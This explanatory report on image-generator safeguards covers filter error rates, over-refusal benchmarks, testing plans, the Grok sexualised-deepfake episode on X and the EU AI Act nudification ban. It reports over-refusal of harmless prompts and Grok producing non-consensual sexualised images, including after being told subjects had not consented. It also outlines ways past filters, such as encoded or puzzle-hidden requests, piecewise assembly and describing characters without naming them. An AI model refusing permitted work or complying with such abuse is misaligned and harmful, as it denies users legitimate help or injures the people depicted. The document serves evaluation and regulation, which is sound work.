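A filter can be accurate and still be wrong most of the times it blocks a request. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are prohibited. If its filter blocks 99% of prohibited requests (its recall) and 1% of allowed ones, it blocks 9,900 prohibited requests and 99,900 allowed ones each day, so about 91% of its blocks are mistakes.

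| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Allowed | 9,990,000 | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

Only 9% of the 109,800 blocked requests are prohibited, so the provider wrongly refuses about ten requests for every prohibited one it stops. A service as large as OpenAI's makes about 57 times as many pictures a day, and at the same rates would wrongly refuse 5.7 million requests daily. A provider also can't treat each block as evidence of bad intent, because closing accounts after a single block would mostly punish innocent people.

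One way to reduce wrongful refusals is to have a second, more expensive model review only the requests that the first filter blocks. Suppose it releases 90% of the allowed requests it reviews and, by mistake, 1% of the prohibited ones. Wrongful refusals then drop from 99,900 to 9,990, while the number of prohibited requests that get through rises from 100 to 199. The second model has to process only about 1% of the traffic, but it can't catch prohibited requests that the first filter let through.

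A provider can also move the threshold at which a classifier blocks. Lowering it catches more prohibited requests but wrongly refuses more allowed ones. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier, or one with more information. Because a miss does far more harm for some kinds of content than for others, it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each category.

Most safety benchmarks measure only one side of this trade-off. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues built *OVERT* in 2025 to measure both for image generators. It has 4,600 harmless prompts that look suspicious, in nine categories, and 1,785 harmful prompts, so a generator can't do well on both sets by refusing everything or nothing. They found that over-refusal was widespread among leading models. Rewriting the harmless prompts to look less suspicious often lost their original meaning.

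All the prompts in *OVERT* lie close to the boundary, so a high refusal rate on it doesn't mean that ordinary users meet refusals that often. In OpenAI's 2025 results, the system with every safeguard on refused 14.4% of allowed requests in the conversations by outside testers but only 0.7% in the real-world scenarios. However, requests near the boundary often come from people with a serious purpose, such as nurses preparing teaching material or historians illustrating a war, and an average over all users doesn't show how often they are refused.

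### Characters that nobody names

Blocking a copyrighted character's name is easy, but users can get around the block by accident if they describe the character without knowing its name. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), Luxi He and colleagues tested image and video generators on 50 popular characters. The models could still draw them from prompts that left out the names, and sometimes a couple of generic words were enough. Such prompts could also produce Mario after he had been erased from a model.

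Luxi He and colleagues also tested prompt rewriting, which OpenAI had used with DALL-E 3. A chat model replaces the character's name with a general description before passing the prompt to the generator. Their main finding was that rewriting alone is not enough, because the new prompt may still describe the character closely enough for the generator to draw it. Adding a negative prompt with the character's name and typical features worked better, and a hosted service can apply this negative prompt to every request.

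In 2025, OpenAI added a similar rule for art, refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist. A check for artists' names will miss a prompt that describes an artist's brushwork and subjects instead.

An output check avoids the problem of wording, because it compares the finished picture with the character itself. He and colleagues used a model that processes both images and text to judge whether a character had appeared, and a service could run a similar model on every picture. The difficulty is scale. If a catalogue contains $K$ characters, and a harmless picture wrongly matches each one with probability $f$, the chance of at least one false match is about

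$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

If the service checked each picture against 10,000 characters, with a false match rate of one in a million for each character, it would wrongly block about 1% of harmless pictures. The provider would also have to decide whether to allow parodies and lookalikes, and make exceptions for licensees. It can do this for a few hundred famous characters whose owners have complained, but could hardly do it for every character ever drawn.

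How well OpenAI prevents images of copyrighted characters is unknown. The Images 2.5 card gives separate results for eight policy areas, from sexual content to political images, but not for copyrighted characters.

### What theory rules out

Better classifiers will lower all of these failure rates, but two theoretical papers, both about language models, conclude that no filter can guarantee safety against every possible user.

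David Glukhov and colleagues published *LLM Censorship* in 2023. They consider a filter that tries to decide whether a text is permissible by its meaning. Their argument has three parts, each with its own assumptions:

- If the model's output can be any computer program, and the rule concerns what the program does, then no filter can decide every case correctly. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s about what computers can decide.
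- If the model can encode its answer in a form that the user can decode and the filter can't, the filter has no means of telling a prohibited answer from a permitted one.
- If a user can assemble something prohibited from several pieces that are each permitted, a filter that judges each piece separately will pass them all.

They conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem, where designers assume an intelligent opponent, and should not expect a better classifier to solve it.

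The part about programs has little bearing on pictures, because the number of possible pictures of a fixed size is finite. A complete list of the prohibited ones could exist in principle, although nobody could write it. The argument about assembling pieces applies directly, since a user can combine harmless pictures in ordinary editing software outside the service.

Sarah Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, assume that the filter has less computing power than the model it protects. This is realistic because a filter as large as the model would make every request far more expensive. They also make standard cryptographic assumptions, including that some puzzles take a known amount of computing to solve and have no shortcuts. A user can then hide a request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter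 does not.

For some models, then, harmful prompts $x_h$ and harmless prompts $x_o$ exist that look the same to every fast filter $F$:

$$\big|\Pr[F \text{ blocks } x_h]-\Pr[F \text{ blocks } x_o]\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. The first probability is the filter's recall on these prompts and the second is its false-alarm rate, so the two must be almost equal. A filter that blocks 99% of the hidden harmful prompts also blocks about 99% of the harmless ones that look like them. A second result shows that output filtering can be just as hard in certain settings. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe by themselves, and that the model's own training has to contribute.

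These are worst-case results. The theorem proves that such models and prompts exist, but not how often real users send such prompts or whether today's image generators could decode them. An older diffusion model with a small text encoder almost certainly could not. A chat product that reasons before it draws is closer to the kind of model in the proof, so the result may matter more as generators improve. Image services do have one advantage, because a user who wants a ready-to-view picture must get it in a form that people can recognise, and the output filter receives the same picture.

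A filter that stops 96% of prohibited pictures from ordinary adversarial prompts is therefore still useful, and neither paper argues otherwise. The theorems rule out the claim that no user will ever get past it. A provider can measure and lower the failure rate $r_p$ on a stated kind of request, but no external filter can guarantee that $W_k$, the chance that the best possible strategy succeeds, will be small. The provider can still make attempts slower and harder by limiting their number and closing accounts with a pattern of misuse. Neither measure requires the filter to recognise every prohibited request.

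## Testing the complete service and correcting it after launch

Filters and account limits work only on the requests that pass through them. A provider might check prompts on its website but not in its API, or check new images but not edited ones. Testing each filter separately won't reveal these gaps, because a filter can perform as measured while some requests bypass it. The provider also has to test the complete service by sending requests the way users do and counting how many prohibited images come back.

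### A test plan

The plan begins with a list of every way to get a picture out of the service. It should include the app, the website, the programming interface, any social network with the generator built in, and the editing mode of each. Settings may differ between free and paid accounts and between countries. Five entry points, tested in six languages with and without an uploaded photograph, already make 60 combinations. Running 3,000 tests on each, the number needed under the rule of three for a limit of 0.1%, would take 180,000 pictures.

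A missing filter is much easier to find than a low failure rate. If half of the prohibited requests get through at some entry point, ten independent tests have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. A tester can therefore look for gaps by running about 20 prompts through each of the 60 combinations, about 1,200 tests in total. The long series of tests can then focus on the combinations that are used most or could do the most harm, such as edits of uploaded photographs. Native speakers should write the prompts for each language, because translated English prompts miss slang and local euphemisms.

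Ordinary testers use the service as customers would, and find wrongful refusals and prohibited pictures that nobody asked for. Adversarial testers try to get prohibited content within a stated limit on time and attempts. The provider should report the two sets of results separately, because a combined average would depend mostly on how many testers of each kind it hired.

The provider should also set the rules for launch before anyone sees a result, including the number of tests, the highest acceptable failure rate for each category, and who has the authority to stop the launch. Otherwise a team under pressure can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a series of 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of producing no failures. If the team runs three such series and reports the best one, the chance of reporting zero failures rises to 75%.

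Every change to the model, a filter or the interface calls for another round of testing, with both new prompts and those that failed before. Interface changes are easy to overlook because they don't change the model's behaviour, but a new button can multiply the number of prohibited requests, so that the same failure rate produces many more prohibited pictures.

Outside testers need accounts that the provider won't close when their prompts trigger a filter, and permission to publish what they find. They should run some tests without notifying the provider. Providers may refuse this access. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that the social network X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images made without consent. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to data, according to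 Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

### When the test may be a crime

A successful adversarial test for CSAM produces material that is illegal to possess in many countries. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, notes that UK law prohibits possessing intimate or sexual images of anyone under 18, including artificial ones. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been unlawful in the UK to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of another person without consent, which is another reason to test for NCII only with consenting volunteers.

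In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would create an exception for CSAM testing. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to check whether a model can produce such material. Before relying on the exception, a company has to confirm that the power is in force and that it holds an authorisation covering the planned test.

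EU law leaves a similar problem because its exception for red-teaming applies only where national law provides a defence. A provider that tests in several countries needs to check the law in each.

In the United States, federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess CSAM, including computer-generated pictures indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. It offers a defence to people who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. That defence may help someone who came across a picture by accident, but it is unlikely to help a tester who planned to generate thousands.

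Most testers therefore use proxies. One is a harmless stand-in, like the child wearing glasses in Creţu and colleagues' study. Testers can also disconnect the image generator, send written requests to the prompt check and the chat model, and count how many would have reached the generator. This produces no pictures, but it tests only the service's first layers.

A tester can also measure the parts separately and combine them. Let $a$ be the share of children's photographs that the service mistakes for photographs of adults, and $u$ the share of undressing requests that succeed when the service believes that the person is an adult. The estimated failure rate for children is then about

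$$r_{\text{child}}\approx a\,u.$$

The upload classifier that OpenAI tested in 2025 missed 3% of children. If 5% of undressing requests succeeded on photographs of adult volunteers, multiplying the two rates would give an estimated success rate of 0.15% for photographs of children, or about one request in 670. This calculation assumes that the other safeguards work equally well on every photograph the service classifies as an adult's, which may be wrong for teenagers who look older. An estimate this high is reason enough to stop a launch, though a low estimate would not prove that the service is safe.

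### Grok on X

The best-documented failure of a complete service began in late December 2025 and involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which also owned X at the time. Grok has its own app and website, and an account on X that replies publicly to other users. According to TechSpot, xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content to Grok in August.

In December, Musk announced that X users could edit any picture posted on the network with one click. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a report by the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, dates the surge in use to 29 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson, dates it to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762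 pictures in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs, and the results appeared in public.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Replies made up 95.3% of them, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. The posts included questions as well as picture requests, but they suggest that users seldom asked for edits to photographs they had posted themselves. X could have let only the account that posted a picture edit the people in it. This would not have established consent or required an image classifier, but it would have stopped strangers from using the edit button on other people's posts.

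By 2 January the French government had called some of Grok's output "clearly illegal". Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that Grok had published pictures of minors in minimal clothing, although its acceptable use policy prohibits sexualising children. The security company Malwarebytes reported in *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) that xAI called the problem an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards. But Bouchaud collected 20,000 Grok pictures from the week up to 1 January, without selecting for content, and 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

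X also sought to hold users responsible. A spokesperson told journalists that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, including permanent suspension. Such penalties apply only after a picture has been made. They would also have been slow to work at this scale, since about 8,500 users had requested the pictures in Bouchaud's collection alone.

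### How many pictures?

Four outside counts cover roughly the same period. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of output. Her hourly figure comes from The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*, and her percentage from TechSpot. The last two hourly averages in the table are calculated from the published totals.

| Count | Period | What it counted | Share of Grok's pictures | Average per hour |
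|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not estimated |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing pictures | 85% | About 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 65% | About 11,400 |

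The counts differ partly because they measure different things. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center found almost two million sexualised pictures of women, which is close to Conger and colleagues' estimate of 1.8 million over a slightly shorter period. Oh's figures are harder to reconcile. If 6,700 pictures an hour were 85% of the output she saw, the total was about 7,900 an hour, while Conger and colleagues' data imply an average of about 20,000. She may have captured only part of the output, or a quieter day.

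The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures that Grok produced in those 11 days. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, which the Center scaled up to 3,002,712. With a sample this large, random error is only about 30,000 pictures either way. The classifier's mistakes matter much more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged pictures that really are sexualised) with recall $R$ (the share of sexualised pictures that the tool flags):

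$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad \text{true count}=\text{flagged count}\times\frac{P}{R}.$$

An F1 of 95% could mean perfect precision and 90.5% recall, which would put the true total at about 3.3 million. It could also mean 90.5% precision and perfect recall, which would put it at about 2.7 million. The estimate of three million is therefore uncertain by about 10%, even if the tool was as accurate on these pictures as in the Center's own check.

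The estimate for children is less precise. The sample contained 101 sexualised pictures of people who appeared clearly under 18, which scales up to 23,338, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from random error alone. Researchers checked ages by hand but took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, so the count may leave out some of the worst material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as CSAM, which the data don't support because the Center's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear.

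The definition also limits what the larger figure shows. A bikini picture counted as sexualised but might show none of the body parts listed in EU law. The Center did not analyse the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell which people had consented, which pictures were edits, or which originals were already sexualised. The 65% is a share of published pictures, not a failure rate. Calculating how often Grok fulfilled prohibited requests would also require data on the requests it refused, and only the company has a full record of those.

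### What the restrictions changed

X first limited picture generation by the account to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues or 9 January according to the Center. The number of pictures fell significantly, but Futurism reported that paying users could still undress people in pictures and that Grok's website still produced sexual pictures for free. The restriction reduced the number of people who could misuse the account but did not make the safeguards better at detecting misuse.

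On 14 January X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok's account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. It would also block the generation of pictures of real people in such clothing in countries where those pictures are illegal. X said it had "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation", non-consensual nudity or unwanted sexual content.

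The next day, 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in the Center's sample were still on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that some pictures remained available through their direct links after X removed the posts. Musk had said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement concerned nudity and the Center's sample included swimwear, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but he was answering a narrower question than the public was asking.

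Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had evidently blocked the best-known version of the request. Whether the leotard and swimsuit images broke X's new rule depends on what counts as "revealing clothing". The restrictions did not apply to Grok's app or website, which continued to make sexual content in private. X and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

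Nine Reuters reporters then tested the service with their own prompts. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that the chatbot still made sexualised pictures of people after the reporters said the subjects did not consent. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* adds that it did so even after being told that the photographs showed abuse victims. The public account, however, no longer produced as many such pictures as before.

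The Reuters test used only a few dozen prompts, too few to give a precise failure rate. It is still strong evidence of a basic fault, because the prompts stated that the subject had not consented and Grok sometimes complied anyway. Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot declined similar requests, so the technology to recognise them was available.

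Later reports mix new pictures with old ones. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on Grok's platform. Pictures still online may predate the restrictions, so the report is stronger evidence of incomplete removal than of continued generation. In September, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's finding that Grok had enabled users to generate CSAM. The New York Times also found that people were still sharing such material on X, including some that authorities had already flagged. X said it had made changes to restrict Grok.

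### The investigations so far

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it had done to protect British users. X answered in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to update their risk assessment before making a significant change to the service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). A one-click editing button on a network of this size seems to be such a change. The law also requires platforms to remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

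Under the Act, Ofcom can investigate pictures that users share on X, but it said in February that it could not investigate illegal pictures made by the standalone Grok chatbot. This is because the Act does not generally cover a private exchange between one user and a chatbot that neither searches the web nor produces pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, opened a separate investigation into X and xAI, which covers the use of personal data in developing and running Grok and whether safeguards against harmful pictures were adequate.

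Nine months later, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, explains that Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornographic posts, a fault unrelated to the Grok reports. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom made no finding on the duties it set aside and said it might return to them. It planned another update before the end of the year.

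The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It is examining whether X should have sent it a separate risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

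On 3 December 2026, the day after the EU's ban on such systems began to apply, Vergnolle said the outcome of the Commission's case was still open. The €120 million fine from December 2025 was for other breaches. So neither regulator has established that X broke the law over Grok, and there is no official failure rate to compare with the outside counts.

### Google and OpenAI in December 2025

WIRED had reported similar misuse of Google's and OpenAI's image tools in the same month. According to a summary by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, some users uploaded photographs of clothed women and generated realistic pictures of them in bikinis without their consent. They also exchanged advice about getting past the filters on a Reddit forum with more than 200,000 followers. Reddit removed the posts and closed the forum after WIRED alerted it.

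Google replied that its terms do not allow sexually explicit content. OpenAI said that users may not alter a person's appearance without consent. Both answers describe rules for users, and neither includes a failure rate. Google also did not say whether it considers a bikini picture sexually explicit. If it doesn't, the fault may be in the specification, and a more accurate filter would not have helped. OpenAI's rule clearly covers the pictures, so the problem there is enforcement.

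WIRED documented individual cases, which are not enough to establish whether these tools were nearly as unsafe as Grok or much safer. Outsiders could count Grok's pictures because its account published them, while pictures made in ChatGPT or Gemini usually stay in a private chat unless the user shares them. Reuters' comparison of Grok with ChatGPT suggests that ChatGPT's safeguards were better at recognising plain requests, but how many similar pictures its users made is unknown.

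### Correcting a failure

A provider can correct a failure only if it can find out what happened. For each picture, it should be able to recover the request, the entry point, the versions of the model and filters, and each filter's result. Without a record of the entry point, an engineer may fix the app and leave the same gap in the programming interface. Logs should also include refusals, because a user who succeeds after 40 blocked attempts has exposed a weakness in the filter and probably intends to misuse the service.

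To detect abuse, the provider looks for patterns across requests. One blocked picture is weak evidence of abuse because filters are often wrong. An account that uploads photographs of 30 different women and asks for less clothing in each deserves a closer look, even if every request passed the filter. The provider can slow the account down while a person reviews it, which does less harm than an automatic ban if the suspicion is wrong.

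The people in the pictures are often the first to notice a failure. They may have no account with the service, so the reporting form should work without one. After a report, the provider should remove every copy it controls, including the file behind a direct link, and store a hash that blocks further uploads of the same picture. It should also send the case to the team that maintains the filters, because if moderators only delete the picture, the next user can make it again.

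To stop large-scale failures, the provider needs a switch that turns off one feature at every entry point without shutting down the whole service. Grok, for example, produced about 273,000 sexualised pictures a day by the Center's average. At that rate, if X had switched off Grok's picture generation at the end of 2 January, when the problem was already in the news, it would have prevented roughly 1.6 million of them by the end of 8 January. Users would have lost a popular new feature for those six days.

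Time to repair should be measured, like the failure rate. The measurement should start at the first credible report and record when the provider contains the problem, when it removes existing copies, and when a new test confirms the repair. Counting from 2 January, X took about a week to limit access on its network and 12 days to prohibit the edits. The app and website were still making sexual content after 20 days.

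A provider can respond to every report within an hour and still make wrong decisions. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed illegal hate and terrorist content, although X had become faster at moderating it. A provider should therefore have a second reviewer check a sample of closed cases, and publish the share of wrong decisions alongside its response time.

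A retest after the repair should start with the requests that exposed the problem, then try similar ones at every entry point. In Grok's case, a tester with access to the website and a list of other revealing garments could have found the remaining gaps in an afternoon.

### Monitoring and privacy

Monitoring creates a new risk. The log of an image-editing service contains private photographs, many of them showing people who never agreed to the service's terms. It may also contain the pictures the service was supposed to prevent. In recital 12, the European Union suggests that providers in control of their systems could track and report misuse, but only in full compliance with privacy and data-protection law.

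Estimating how often the service fails requires little private data. By the rule of three, a random sample of 3,000 pictures will probably contain at least one failure if the failure rate is 0.1%. Detecting a sudden failure takes far fewer pictures. During the 11 days that the Center studied, a random sample of 20 Grok pictures would have contained about 13 sexualised ones on average. A reviewer who looked at 20 pictures a day, with no names attached, would have noticed the problem on the first day.

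Finding the people responsible takes much more, because the provider has to link requests to accounts, keep those records for some time and let staff look at them. A false alarm over a parent's innocent holiday photograph could then lead to a closed account or a report to the police. It makes sense to keep account-level records only briefly unless a strong signal justifies keeping them longer, to restrict who can open them, and to require human review before any report based on a classifier alone. The provider should also keep these records out of its training data.

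A provider that deletes its logs after a month can't investigate a complaint about anything older. Regulators may also need the evidence. In January the Commission ordered X to preserve all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary pictures quickly and keep the counts, filter results and software versions for years. These records contain little about any individual, but they show how often the service failed and when the provider knew about the failures.

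## What the law requires a provider to show

Such records can also help to decide whether a provider has broken EU law, because the EU's ban on AI systems that generate NCII or CSAM has applied since 2 December 2026. For a general-purpose image generator, compliance depends largely on whether the safeguards work and whether the provider can prove that they do.

### Two ways to break the ban

Article 5(1a) of the EU AI Act limits the ban on offering a system to two cases. One is a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. Under the Act, intended purpose depends partly on the provider's advertising and instructions, so a provider that sells an app as a way to undress people in photographs can't avoid the ban by forbidding that use in its terms.

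The other case covers generators built for something else. Offering one is illegal if both of these statements are true:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

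Let $I$ mean that the material is the intended purpose, $F$ that it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, $P$ that the safeguards reliably prevent it, and $C$ that the provider can correct misuse. The rule is then

$$\text{banned} = I \ \text{or}\ \big(F \ \text{and not}\ (P \ \text{and}\ C)\big).$$

A provider needs both $P$ and $C$. Even excellent filters are not enough if nobody can report a failure, and a provider whose filters stop very little does not meet the requirement by deleting every reported picture within an hour.

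William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a guide from an Irish law firm, explains that capability alone does not trigger the ban. But after the Grok affair, no provider of a photo editor can plausibly claim that it did not foresee undressing requests. "Reproducible" is harder to interpret because the regulation does not define it. An image that nobody can generate again presumably doesn't count. A prompt that works once in 100 attempts probably does, since a user who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

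It is also unclear whether to judge foreseeability with the filters on or off. It makes more sense to ask first what the system could produce without its filters, and then whether the safeguards prevent it. If the filters counted at the first step, a well-filtered service would pass immediately, and the wording about adequate safeguards would be almost redundant. If they don't count, almost every generator that can draw both realistic people and nudity meets the foreseeability condition, and its legality depends on whether its safeguards are adequate.

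### What counts as adequate

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls, prompt guardrails, classification and filtering, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and procedures for acting on reports. It doesn't mention concept erasure, but the list is not exhaustive. The recital doesn't require a provider to use every measure.

The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material. Because of the word "demonstrably", a provider that has never tested its filter cannot meet this standard, however good the filter is. William Fry infers from the list that a provider relying only on its contract terms would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

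The article and the recital don't quite match, because "reliably prevent" sounds stricter than "sufficiently reduce". A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The two phrases are compatible if "reliably" allows some failures, as it must if any capable generator is to remain legal, but how many it allows is unknown.

The state of the art is also hard to establish because the companies' published figures are too patchy to compare. A regulator can see which kinds of safeguards they use but would need unpublished data to judge how well those safeguards work. If the whole industry were careless, a provider could easily match it, so the requirement to reduce the likelihood sufficiently is an important second test.

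The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft. They complement its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) describes as non-binding. Even the final version will not bind the courts, so a provider can use the guidelines to plan its tests, but following them will not guarantee that it wins a case.

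William Fry recommends that providers have a written assessment of whether prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible, evidence of their safeguards and how they tested them, and a process for acting on reports. Businesses that build on another company's generator should ask the supplier to confirm that its safeguards are adequate, and check the warranties in their contract.

### Fines and enforcers

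The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to William Fry, the higher of the two applies to most companies and the lower to small and medium-sized enterprises. The 7% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million.

Under these rules, the maximum fine jumps sharply once a company is too large for the reduction. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €40 million risks at most €2.8 million, while a larger one with a turnover of €100 million risks the full €35 million, more than a third of its annual sales. A small nudification app that earns €1 million a year risks only €70,000. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the harm to small, often offshore sites, from which authorities would also find it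 difficult to collect a fine.

National market surveillance authorities are the primary enforcers, as TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports. The Commission's AI Office generally takes over when the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Office can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. If a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will open a case. That delay may be acceptable for a disputed test result but would be far too long for a failure like Grok's.

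The Commission also supervises AI systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. According to Recital 32, this supervision starts with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle's study shows the weakness of this approach, since X's reports had left Grok out. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

People and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had assessed the risk from nudification apps and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. The answers can lead to an investigation and a fine, though a request does not itself establish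 a breach, according to tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* (2026).

The rules for users are narrower. Article 5(1a) prohibits using a system only when the user's purpose is to make the prohibited material, so producing it by accident is not a breach. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish digital-rights blog, writes that the ban also covers private individuals. William Fry points out, however, that the AI Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity from users' duties. National criminal law therefore still largely governs their conduct.

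### A hosted photo editor

Suppose a company runs a photo-editing app on its own computers. Before launch, it sends 30,000 undressing requests through the app, using photographs of volunteers and widely varied prompts. Human reviewers find 12 pictures that would have been prohibited without the volunteers' consent. The failure rate is 0.04%, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.065% if the tests are independent.

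The company fixes the weaknesses that caused the 12 failures and tests the app again with new prompts. It also reviews accounts that repeatedly make undressing requests, and lets people without an account report a picture.

Undressing people is a foreseeable misuse of the app, so the company has to show that its safeguards are adequate. It has good evidence on both prevention and correction, but an authority could still object to the failure rate. If users make 200,000 undressing requests a year, a rate of 0.04% means about 80 prohibited pictures, or 130 at the upper limit. If a rival editor fails a tenth as often in the same test, the company will also struggle to claim that it matches the state of the art.

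One more fact could change the outcome. Suppose that the company also sells access through an API but forgot to connect the photo check there, so half of the undressing requests succeed. If 1% of these requests come through the API, the average failure rate is

$$0.99\times0.04\% + 0.01\times50\% \approx 0.54\%.$$

The average failure rate across the app and the API looks tolerable, but anyone who discovers the API can use it to undress the person in a photograph in two attempts on average. The app's good results don't excuse the API's failures, so the company should report failure rates separately for each way of using the service, and an authority should ask for them.

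The evidence will be weaker for CSAM, because the company may have to rely on proxies. An authority that wants better evidence would first have to ensure that someone can lawfully collect it.

Which authority supervises a company depends on who developed its model. If the company rents the model from another developer, a national authority will normally handle the case. If it developed its own general-purpose model, the AI Office normally will. Two companies whose editors have identical failure rates could therefore answer to different authorities.

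### An open-weight release

It is less clear how the ban applies to a developer that publishes weights. Alexandersson notes that the AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to prohibited systems, but he doubts that distributing weights alone falls under the ban in the same way as offering a finished system. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Publishing weights alone may therefore fall outside the ban, while a package with a ready-to-run program or an online demo looks much more like a system.

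Recital 12 mentions open-source releases when discussing how to correct misuse, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. This raises the question of which changes by users the developer is responsible for.

Suppose a laboratory publishes an image-editing model, a program that runs it, and a separate output filter. The laboratory measures how often undressing requests succeed after various changes. The failure rates in the table are invented, and the last column gives a plausible reading of the law that no court has confirmed.

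| What the user does | Failure rate | Significant technical modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the program as published | 0.5% | No |
| Switches off the separate filter | 15% | Probably not, if it takes one setting |
| Loads someone else's LoRA made for undressing | 80% | Unclear, because loading it is easy but training it took work |
| Collects pictures and fine-tunes the model | 85% | More likely |

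The laboratory would be unwise to rely on the 0.5% rate. Switching off the filter is a foreseeable way to bypass the safeguards, and if it is not a significant modification, the relevant rate is 15%. The laboratory would then have to build more of the protection into the weights before release, but tests by Creţu and colleagues and by Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that this protection may not survive further training. Whether the laboratory can comply may therefore depend largely on which changes the authorities count as significant modifications.

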